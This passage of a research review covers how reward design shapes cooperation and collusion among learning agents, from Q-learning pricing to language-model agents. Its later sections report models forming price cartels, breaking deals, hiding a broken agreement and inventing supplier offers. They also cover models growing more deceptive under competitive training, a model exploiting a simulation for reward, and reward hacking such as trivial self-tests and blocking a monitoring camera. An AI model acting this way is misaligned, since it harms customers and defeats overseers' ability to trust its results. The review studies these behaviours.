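With random exploration, prices were high only when the agents were patient and had memory. Calvano and colleagues call high prices in that case genuine collusion and other high prices spurious. They also discuss work by Banchio and Mantegazza on agents without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. Those agents could keep alternating between cooperation and defection, because each updated only one Q-value at a time and its estimate for defecting changed faster than the one for cooperating. More random exploration led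 them to defect.

A newer critique, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), accepts that the agents reach high prices but disputes that threats of punishment sustain them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the two-firm market and reproduced the response to a forced price cut. They then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price, just as it did after being undercut. In 914 pairs, the learned strategies led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. In those pairs, the old prices would return after any disturbance, so their return is weak evidence about why the disturbance happened.

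They also calculated the most profitable deviation against each frozen strategy, allowing for more than one period of undercutting. The single forced cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best deviation gained 17.5% on average. This suggests that the agents keep prices high because they have stopped searching for more profitable strategies.

That is hard to reconcile with the original study, where about half the sessions in the main experiment ended in a Nash equilibrium and the agents earned on average only 0.2% less than a best response would have. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after two million steps and reset the game every 10,000, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited for the strategies to settle. The two studies may also measure the forgone profit differently. The punishment of price increases is weaker evidence against the original account, since Calvano and colleagues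 noted in 2023 that a rule that responds to any departure can still deter undercutting. Prices also fell when the agents became less patient, which a purely mechanical account still has to explain.

*Learning to Charge More*, a theory paper from 2025, suggests that both accounts could be right for different learners. It gives conditions under which Q-learners keep prices high without any punishing behaviour, and others under which they would punish undercutting as in grim trigger. In the second case, the punishment is stored in the agents' tables but never used, because neither agent ever undercuts.

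### From simulated sellers to real ones

The algorithms in these simulations take a very long time to learn to keep prices high. At the midpoint of the settings Calvano and colleagues tried, learning took 850,000 periods, or about eight years if firms changed prices every five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object in *Artificial Collusion* (2026) that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 500 periods away keeps about seven trillionths of its weight, so the gains from eventual cooperation count for almost nothing when the agent starts to learn.

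Firms could train their agents in a simulator beforehand, but what the agents learn seems to be specific to the partner they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired agents from different training sessions, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. The agents kept learning and recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated this without further learning, and their agents' average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

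Other algorithms may behave differently. Calvano and colleagues report that Frick found genuine collusion much sooner with actor-critic learners, the same family as the auction bidders of Tan and colleagues. It is also unclear which methods firms use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially important or widespread in real pricing.

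### An agent that waits for its rivals to learn

Q-learning agents treat a rival's learning as an unexplained change in the market. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) introduces FURTHER, an agent that tries to influence how its rivals learn. FURTHER chooses its behaviour based on the policies that all the agents will eventually learn, and it maximises its average reward once they have learned them.

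FURTHER has two parts. One infers the other agents' current strategies from their actions, along with how those strategies change in response to events. The other learns a policy from these inferences. The payoff during a transition has almost no weight if the transition ends. The theory assumes that agents keep exploring enough that the final outcome doesn't depend on where they started.

In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two agents earn a reward only if they choose the same concert, but each prefers a different one. Kim and colleagues paired FURTHER with a Q-learner whose starting values favoured the concert it preferred. FURTHER kept choosing its own preferred concert and earned nothing until the Q-learner switched to that concert. FURTHER then earned 2 in every round.

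Suppose that going along with the Q-learner would have yielded a reward of 1 per round from the start. With discounting, holding out for n rounds is worthwhile only if 2γⁿ is at least 1. The longest worthwhile wait is therefore 13 rounds at a discount factor of 0.95 and 68 at 0.99. If the objective is average reward, any finite wait is worthwhile.

Kim and colleagues compared FURTHER with LILI, which also models how other agents learn but discounts later rewards, and MASAC, which assumes that other agents will not change. LILI often converged to the outcome with the highest reward for the Q-learner. No discount factor γ fixed this, and LILI's learning became unstable as γ approached 1. In a cooperative game with two equilibria, one better than the other, pairs of FURTHER agents consistently reached the better one, while the other methods could get stuck at the worse one.

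FURTHER also did better in larger games. In simulated sumo wrestling between two four-legged robots, where each robot saw only part of its opponent's state, FURTHER won 60.6% of contests against LILI and 63.9% against MASAC. A team of 25 FURTHER agents outperformed a team of 25 LILI agents in a simulated battle. Each experiment used 20 runs.

These gains come from an agent pursuing its own long-term reward, and the whole group does better only in the cooperative game. In the wrestling contests, every extra win for FURTHER is a loss for its opponent. In Bach or Stravinsky, FURTHER's focus on long-term reward determines which agent gets its preferred outcome. A market might end up less fair if one bidder could outwait the others than if all six were short-sighted. Kim and colleagues did not test a pricing game, where such an agent might hold its price high and wait for its rival to follow.

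### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used station prices to study how competition changed. Nobody outside the industry knew which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in how a station set its prices. For example, a station that began to change its price far more often might have switched from a manager to a program. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available.

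Stations that adopt software may differ from those that do not. If a station adopts because local demand is growing, its margin might have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters as an instrument for adoption by its stations. This isolated the part of a station's adoption explained by its brand's decision, assuming that decision did not depend on conditions at the individual station.

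The 2020 working paper by Assad and her co-authors gives these changes in margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs:

| Market | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| Stations without local competitors | None found |
| Stations with local competitors | +9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | None found |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

If two stations each earned 8 cents per litre, a 28% rise would bring their margins to about 10.2 cents. More important than the size of the rise is that margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations adopted the software, which points to an effect on competition. If the software had only forecast demand better or reduced waste, it should also have helped stations without competitors and lone adopters in two-station markets.

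Researchers cannot tell from price data whether the programs used reinforcement learning, how much weight they gave to future profit, or whether they punished price cuts. In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues say that market studies of this kind typically cannot identify the mechanism behind the high prices. Two programs might have learned to avoid a price war, or they might have followed fixed rules that matched each other's price increases.

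A shared software supplier could also explain the higher margins. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by Clark and Ershov, who also co-wrote the petrol study, describes how a software company could act as a hub for coordination among the firms that adopt its product. In that case the stations would not need to learn cooperation from each other. The petrol study is therefore good evidence that margins rose where competing stations both appeared to adopt algorithmic pricing, but weak evidence that independent learners taught themselves to collude.

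### Patience in two kinds of auction

Bidders that buy, as advertisers do, gain by keeping prices low, and the payment rule determines how much patience they need. Suppose two bidders value every item at 10 and take turns to win. In a first-price auction, the bidder whose turn it is bids just above zero and earns about 10. The other could outbid it by a cent and take the item. If that ended the arrangement for good, the waiting bidder would compare 10 now with

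10γ + 10γ³ + 10γ⁵ + … = 10γ/(1 − γ²)

Waiting is at least as good when γ is 0.62 or more.

In a second-price auction, two bidders can take turns winning. The bidder whose turn it is bids 10 and pays nothing because the other bids zero. If the other bidder tried to win instead, it would have to pay 10 for an item worth 10, so it would gain nothing even if it cared only about the current auction. Taking turns is therefore stable at any discount factor. Learners may not find this arrangement, but making them less patient would not prevent it.

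Wen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*, trained pairs of learning bidders under second-price payments. Each bidder has a budget and tries to win as much advertising value as it can. Its reward does not subtract what it pays, but a low price saves budget for later auctions. With a large total budget, they compared bidders rewarded for their own value with bidders rewarded for the total. On average over three ways of dividing the budget:

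| Each bidder's reward | Total value won | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Own value | 57 | 75 |
| Total value | 64 | 28 |

Selfish bidders with more money won items that were worth more to the other bidder. The shared reward stopped this and raised the total value by 12%, but the bidders also learned to bid low, which would worry antitrust authorities, and the platform lost almost two-thirds of its revenue.

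### Alibaba's advertising bidders

Advertisers on Alibaba's platform can state a goal and a budget and leave the bidding to a program. Wen and colleagues designed MAAB, a method for training these programs, to keep the benefit of a group reward without the collapse in revenue. Each bidder receives a share of the total value won by all bidders:

reward for bidder i = total value × e^(bᵢ/τ) / (sum of e^(bⱼ/τ) over all bidders)

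A higher bid bᵢ brings a larger share. The temperature τ controls how much larger. Suppose a rival values an advertising slot at 10 and bids 3. A second bidder values the slot at 6 and can bid 4 and win, or bid 2 and lose:

| Temperature τ | Reward for winning | Reward for losing |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Very large | 3 | 5 |

At low temperatures, the second bidder does best by taking the slot, but at high temperatures it does better by leaving the slot to the rival, which values it more. The formula therefore acts like the weight λ in earlier mixtures of private and social reward, except that it also rewards the bidder for bidding high.

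To protect revenue, MAAB adds a second learner for each bidder, called a bar agent, which sets a minimum bid. A bidder that bids below this bar receives no reward. The bar agent earns the auction payment only if the bidder meets the bar, so it learns to set the highest bar the bidder will still meet. The bar agents are removed after training, and the auction rules stay the same.

The designer has to guess the right level for a fixed bar. In one test, a high fixed bar raised revenue from 99.6 to 164.9 but lowered the total value from 104.0 to 99.3. Bar agents raised revenue to 134.6 and left the total value almost unchanged, at 103.9.

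Training a separate agent for millions of advertisers would be impractical. Wen and colleagues grouped them by whether they wanted clicks, purchases or additions to shopping carts, and trained one agent per group. They tested these agents on a log of 705,140 advertising opportunities from November 2020:

| Method | Value, equal budgets | Revenue, equal budgets | Value, unequal budgets | Revenue, unequal budgets |
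|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 104.1 | 86.8 | 99.6 | 85.0 |
| Shared total | 104.3 | 66.9 | 103.0 | 52.9 |
| MAAB | 105.3 | 80.6 | 103.4 | 69.0 |

With equal budgets, the differences in value are too small to mean much, since each method had only three runs. With unequal budgets, cooperation helped more because it kept the richest group from winning slots that others valued more. In both cases, MAAB's revenue was between the revenues of the two simpler methods.

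Wen and colleagues then used MAAB on 1% of the traffic of Alibaba's Taobao display-advertising system for five days in early 2021. The total value won was 4.6% higher than with bidders trained on their own rewards, and the platform's revenue was 3.9% lower. All three groups of advertisers gained, and they paid about 8% less for each unit of value.

This is unusually direct evidence that a social reward can work outside a simulation. But the reward comes at every time step, so this does not show that bidders can learn from a delayed one. The reward is also based on total value and includes no measure of fairness. Alibaba could introduce it because it runs the bidding programs of all the advertisers involved. Where every firm trains its own algorithm, as the petrol stations may have done, no one can replace the rewards for all of them.

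### When the customer is missing from the total

The simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues make it possible to work out what high prices cost the buyers. With the standard measure of buyers' gain for this demand formula, 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator, the sums per period are:

| | Competitive price, 1.47 | Typical learned price, 1.78 | Monopoly price, 1.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
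| Both sellers' profit | 0.446 | 0.646 | 0.675 |
| Buyers' gain | 0.715 | 0.440 | 0.327 |
| Total | 1.161 | 1.086 | 1.002 |

At the learned price, the sellers earn 45% more than under competition, but buyers lose 38%. The total for everyone falls by 6% because some buyers stop buying products they value at more than the cost of making them. A measure of social welfare that counted only the learning agents would instead show a large improvement.

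Counting only the sellers would do more harm if the designer used the measure as a reward, because sellers trained on their total profit would have a direct incentive to reach the monopoly price. A fairness score would not prevent this, since Jain's index of the two profits is 1 in every column. It could even favour the higher price when sellers' costs differ. When Calvano and colleagues gave one firm lower costs, the higher-cost firm received a disproportionate share of the gains from high prices, which tends to make profits more equal.

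If drivers in the German petrol market buy about as much fuel as before, the higher margins mostly move money from them to the stations, and the combined total for drivers and stations changes little.

In Alibaba's case, the advertisers gained and the platform lost revenue, but their combined benefit probably rose. The advertisers' payments to the platform cancel out in that total, which leaves the value of the advertising. Wen and colleagues measured this value in predicted clicks, purchases and cart additions, so it only roughly indicates monetary value. The total also excludes effects on the shoppers who saw the advertisements.

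Adding customers' welfare to the reward would change what the agents learn, but the designer would still have to decide what outcome to aim for. In the two-firm market, the combined benefit to buyers and sellers is highest when both firms charge only what their products cost to make, which leaves neither firm with a profit.

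## Experiments with language-model agents

Alibaba could give its bidders a group reward because it trained the bidding programs itself. With a language model, a neural network that generates text, designers can also state the goal in words. They can prompt the model to maximise its final balance, or show it how unequally the last game ended. This may change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

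No algorithm discounts a goal in a prompt or traces it back to earlier actions, so it is not a reward in the sense used so far. The model has to work out for itself what the goal requires. Experiments with prompts therefore show how a trained model responds to a long-term goal. To test whether a late reward changes what a model learns, an experiment has to train the weights.

### A model that writes the agents' programs

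In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) tested whether measures of a group's outcome help a language model design cooperation. The model writes a Python program that chooses an agent's actions, and ten agents run copies of it for 1,000 steps. The model then improves the program three times, each time after seeing the latest version and its results.

Gallego used two games, Gathering and Cleanup. In Gathering, agents collect apples that grow back after 25 steps, and an agent can remove a rival for 25 steps by hitting it twice with a beam. Cleanup is the polluted-river game from Hughes and colleagues' experiments. In Gallego's version, an agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 for each cleaning shot, so an agent that only cleans ends up with a negative total reward.

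In some runs, the model saw only the average reward per agent. In others it also saw four measures, each with a definition in words:

| Measure | What it is |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The agents' total reward per step |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini index of the agents' rewards |
| Sustainability | The average step at which agents earn rewards |
| Peace | The average number of agents that no beam has removed |

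Gallego's terms for these conditions, sparse and dense feedback, refer to how much information the model receives. Both kinds of feedback arrive only after the games are over. The prompt also asked for the highest reward per agent in both conditions, so the model could learn from equality but did not have to pursue it.

The two models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro:

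| Game and model | Efficiency, average reward only | Efficiency, all measures | Equality, average reward only | Equality, all measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 4.58 | 4.59 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cleanup, Claude | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 1.79 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

Equality can fall below zero in Cleanup because some agents end with negative rewards. Sustainability was also higher with all the measures in every row, though only negligibly for Gemini in Gathering. Gallego reports no results for peace.

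The largest gain in efficiency was 54%, for Gemini in Cleanup. But each condition had only three runs, and the conditions' results overlapped. Gemini's efficiency in Cleanup ranged from 1.44 to 3.49 with all the measures and from 1.16 to 2.57 without them.

Gallego's explanation is that the average reward can hide the cause of a failure. Suppose that ten agents in Cleanup earn 250 each with four cleaners, but only 150 each with two or seven. A model given only the average of 150 cannot determine whether to add or remove cleaners. Sustainability is low when there are too few cleaners, because the apples run out early, and equality is low when there are too many, because the cleaners earn less than the agents collecting apples. Gathering has no such ambiguity, which would explain why the extra measures raised efficiency so little there.

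The programs are consistent with this account. One program, written by Gemini or Claude with all the measures, assigned more agents to cleaning as pollution rose. Another, based on the average reward, let only four of the ten agents clean, each at a fixed level of pollution. In Gathering, a program written with all the measures assigned each part of the map to the nearest agent and never fired the beam, while one written without them spent many moves fighting.

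Efficiency cannot have helped, because with ten agents and 1,000 steps it is just the average reward divided by 100. The benefit must come from the other measures or from their definitions, which mention preserving resources and avoiding aggression and may have been enough to prompt better ideas. Gallego did not test the measures separately. Showing the definitions with random numbers would distinguish between the two explanations.

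The experiment also removes the conflict between agents. All ten run the same program, so the program with the highest average reward also has the highest total, and the model gains nothing by writing a program that exploits other agents. A test of competition would need a separate model to write each agent's program.

Gallego also found that the social measures can fail to reveal cheating. The programs have access to the simulation and can alter it. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it found five. In one, an agent moved itself onto apples, which raised its reward in Cleanup from 104 to 1,000 against nine agents with an optimised program. The attacks multiplied rewards by up to 59 and also improved the social measures, so a good equality score would not have exposed them. Gallego found no such cheating in the main experiments, where no one had asked for exploits.

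### Vending machines that compete on final balance

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs, several models with separate interests run vending machines at the same location. They order stock, set prices and can write to one another. AI Engineer (2026) lists a run at 2,000 turns. In the single-player version, a model's score is its money at the end of a simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In this report's terms, the score is a private long-term reward, but the models only read about it and do not train on it.

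According to Claude World, a fan site, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals in a February 2026 competition, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Opus 4.6 proposed these prices in a message, whereas Q-learners had to arrive at high prices by trial and error.

Agreements did not always last. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played against Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed.

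Suppose that the three machines sell a total of 90 bottles a day and that customers always choose the cheapest. Under the agreement, each model earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. By undercutting, Sol would earn 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 a day until the others responded. That is slightly less than three days' earnings under the agreement. If undercutting started a lasting price war, it would therefore be a poor choice for a model with most of a year left to play. A model with the goal of maximising its final balance may still weigh the later losses incorrectly.

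Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not reveal this for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business without being asked, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that it invented competing offers from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

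The goal alone cannot explain this conduct, because other models behaved differently with the same goal. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deceptive behaviour. Its successor, Fable 5, again lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor. Fable 5 was also the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. The models' training must therefore affect how they pursue a profit goal.

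Opus 4.8 also earned less, but this may have been because it was less capable in some respects, rather than because it engaged in less misconduct. It did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2 too, a test of drawing floor plans from photographs. No model has come near the maximum possible earnings, even through misconduct. Futurism puts Opus 4.6's average balance in the single-player version at just over $8,000, while Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

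Andon Labs has documented what models do when told to maximise their own money, but it has not reported runs with a different goal. It could keep everything else the same and score each model on the combined balance, or on its own balance plus a bonus for equality. The comparison would need many runs, since a single proposal early in the year can affect the rest of the run.

### Setting prices with and without messages

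A simpler market produced the same kind of agreement. In the forum post *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could send messages. All the models tested used the messages to agree on minimum prices. The markets had no scripted traders for comparison, and a channel for private messages makes collusion an obvious idea.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a market modelled on that of Calvano and colleagues. The prompt told each agent to maximise long-run profit, and the agents saw past prices and profits but could not communicate. Their prices settled above the competitive level within 300 periods, far sooner than those of the Q-learners Calvano and colleagues studied. This weakens the objection that algorithms learn to collude too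 slowly to matter.

The wording of the prompt also affected prices. They were lower when the prompt reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, but still above the competitive level. Neither prompt mentioned collusion. A firm could therefore raise its prices with harmless-looking wording, and a designer who steers agents with a prompt has to expect similar surprises.

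### What happens when training rewards competition

Training that rewards a model for beating rivals can change its behavior even if the prompt stays the same. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models compete to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A language model simulated an audience of different people and chose the winning messages. El and Zou then trained the competing models on those messages.

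The models became more successful, but also less honest:

| Contest | Gain in success | Increase in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The increases are relative to the models' earlier behaviour, so a large percentage increase can start from a low rate. The audience was also simulated, and real customers might notice false claims or stop buying from a seller that had misled them.

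The reward in these contests is private and arrives after every message. A longer horizon would help only if dishonesty eventually reduced the model's reward, for example through returned products. Otherwise, the designer would have to reward accuracy as well.

Repeated games show the same effect of private rewards more directly. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models on their own payoffs in social dilemmas. The models initially tended to cooperate but learned to exploit others. Training that accounted for how the other agents would learn produced higher joint payoffs and made the models harder to exploit. As in LIO and FURTHER, each agent still pursued its own reward.

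In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They changed its reward to either the sum of both players' payoffs or a penalty for defecting against a player that had just cooperated. These rewards could make a model give up a selfish strategy it had previously learned, and some of the new behaviour carried over to other simple games. This supports the idea that a social reward can redirect a language model, but the reward came in every round and the model could see exactly what the other player had done.

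### Why the final win was a poor teacher

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on a reward that came only at the end of the game. In games such as Werewolf and Avalon, players have secret roles on opposing sides, and they use discussion and votes to work out who is on which side and to persuade the others.

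The models were small by current standards, with between 4 and 14 billion parameters. In the first experiments, one player learned while fixed language models controlled the others. The learner received 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. Results across six games were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only about 0.25 over all of training. Only Secret Hitler, where elections and policies give clearer evidence of who is on which side, ended fairly high, at 0.63.

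As with the six bidders and their fairness score, the final result rewards or punishes everything a player said. A player may correctly identify a werewolf and still lose because nobody listens, or make a foolish accusation and win because an opponent makes a worse mistake.

One role in Avalon shows that a late reward can work when a single decision determines most of the outcome. If the evil side fails in its missions, its Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin, a player who knows who is evil. Models that always played the Assassin improved steadily from wins and losses alone, while models in the three other roles tested did not. The Assassin models also wrote much shorter messages, apparently because what they said before the final choice had little effect on the result.

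For the other roles, Zhang and colleagues replaced the win with rewards for intermediate steps:

reward = reading + influence + progress − penalties

Each part has its own weight. Reading measures whether a player's stated suspicions are correct. If there are two werewolves, a player who names both and one innocent person scores 0.8. Influence measures whether other players then vote as the player intended. Progress covers events such as expelling an opponent. The penalties discourage giving invalid answers and revealing secret information.

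They still recorded wins, but only to check whether better reading and influence led to better results. Keeping the win out of the reward has the advantage that a rising win rate is not just a model learning to satisfy its own test. The results were good:

| Game | Win rate at the start | Win rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, six players | 25% | Nearly 100% |
| Werewolf, nine players | 10% | 95–100% |
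| Avalon | Near 0% | 65–75% |

In nine-player Werewolf, the trained side also won between 72% and 96% of games against nine models, most of which were not its immediate opponent in training.

The reward cannot explain all of the improvement over the earlier runs, because those trained one player while these trained everyone on a side, which gives players more chance to coordinate. A fair comparison would train the whole side on wins alone. Zhang and colleagues mention preliminary runs in which wins gave a sparse and unstable signal, but do not show them alongside the others. The good side also wins Werewolf by expelling opponents, so the reward for progress is close to a reward for winning.

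Prompting without training had a smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues asked models on Werewolf's good side to state their suspicions and plan how to influence the other players. Doing both raised the win rate by 3 to 13 percentage points. For one model, planning influence without stating suspicions lowered its win rate from 21% to 12%, presumably because it persuaded the other players to vote for the wrong person.

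The intermediate rewards are "social" in a narrower sense than a social reward, because they make one side better at defeating the other and do not measure whether the group as a whole is better off. In a separate test, models learned to protect a werewolf by directing votes towards innocent players. The method also depends on a simulator that has a record of every secret role. A broker could not check bidders' beliefs this way because it has no comparable record of their private valuations.

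### Finer credit for turns and teammates

Researchers have also kept the final result as the main reward and tried to divide it more accurately among individual actions. Many language-model agents train with GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same task and compares their results. If two of eight attempts succeed, GRPO makes every action in those two more likely, including useless ones, and every action in the other six less likely.

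Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, adjust the credit for each action using the environment's immediate response. Their method, EFCA, works on three timescales: the final result, the response to the latest action, and the responses to the last few actions. It multiplies the ordinary return for each step by

weight = 1 + λ × (α × latest response + β × recent history)

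within fixed limits. The latest response counts as 1 if the action worked, −1 if it failed and 0 if the result is unclear. The history term is negative if several actions in a row achieved nothing. With λ at 0.4 and α at 1.5, a successful action has a weight of 1.6 and a failed one 0.4. Unlike DRACO2's attention weights, these weights distinguish actions that helped from actions that did not.

On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, EFCA raised a small model's success rate from 92.0% to 95.3%. Removing either of the two new signals reduced the rate to about 91%. Huo and colleagues report an improvement from 92.0% to 96.0% for a larger model, but their listed results for the older method are identical for both model sizes, to the second decimal in every task. One set may be a copying error, so the gain for the larger model is uncertain.

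*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) instead estimates how much each turn changes the chance of success. During training, it compares how likely the model was to take an action with and without a hint about how to do the task. An action that the hint makes more likely counts as evidence of success. The same evidence changes the estimate more when the outcome is in doubt. It might raise the estimated chance from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%, so the turn that started at 50% would receive much more credit.

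At the larger of two model sizes, AgentOPSD achieved 89.1% success on ALFWorld, compared with 81.2% for GRPO. Li also found that GRPO's success rate fell by 2.9 percentage points for every extra turn a type of task required, while AgentOPSD's fell by 0.5. This fits the idea that finer credit assignment helps most with long delays, but the estimates come from only six types of task.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for teams of agents. A planner divides a question into parts and workers search for the answers, with the planner and workers sharing one model. Each worker receives the team's reward for a correct final answer, a reward for using its tools properly, and a difference reward for its own contribution. The name SHARP refers to Shapley values, but the method removes only one worker at a time, so workers that could replace each other may get no credit.

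SHARP answered an average of 32.6% of questions correctly across four tests. The best earlier team method, which gave every agent the same reward, answered 30.8%, and a single agent trained with GRPO answered 27.9%. Giving each agent separate credit seems to help, but moving from one agent to a team accounted for more of the improvement.

EFCA and AgentOPSD trained single agents, and SHARP trained a team with a shared goal. None of these experiments included a rival that was also learning. When an environment returns "nothing happens", the agent has a reliable sign of failure, but a bidder that loses an auction may have failed or may have helped make the outcome fairer.

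### The case for short horizons

Better credit assignment for delayed rewards can be undesirable. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) argues that an agent trained on long-run outcomes can learn to exploit flaws in its reward through a series of steps that each look harmless to a human overseer. An algorithm that is better at tracing the final reward back to earlier steps teaches the whole series more effectively.

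Their alternative trains each step without any reward from later steps. The agent receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be in future. The agent can still plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer already considers sensible.

In one experiment with MONA, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its final reward depends on passing its own tests. Suppose thorough tests lead to an average final reward of 0.6 and trivial tests lead to 1. Ordinary training teaches the model to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the final reward does not affect how the model writes the tests. If the overseer gives thorough tests a reward of 0.8 and trivial ones 0.1, the model learns to write thorough tests.

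Farquhar and colleagues found that with ordinary training, the model's measured reward rose while the real quality of its programs fell. MONA avoided this problem. They found similar results in a loan-review task, where a model could hide forbidden information in one step for use in the next, and in a grid world, where an agent could block a camera to collect more reward than its designers intended. MONA prevented these strategies without requiring the overseer to detect them.

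With MONA, the agent cannot learn good long-term strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Someone also has to provide the approval, and poor approval leads to poor behaviour. MONA does not prevent an agent from exploiting its reward within a single step. The experiments cover only a few tasks with one agent at a time, so they don't show how the method would work among competing agents.

Sellers could exploit a late fairness score by taking turns winning at high prices, without any single bid looking suspicious. Farquhar and colleagues describe this kind of exploitation. Sellers with short horizons in a first-price auction would have less reason to keep to such an arrangement, since each could earn more now by undercutting the others. But they would also have no reason to take turns at fair prices unless the broker approved each decision to hold back.
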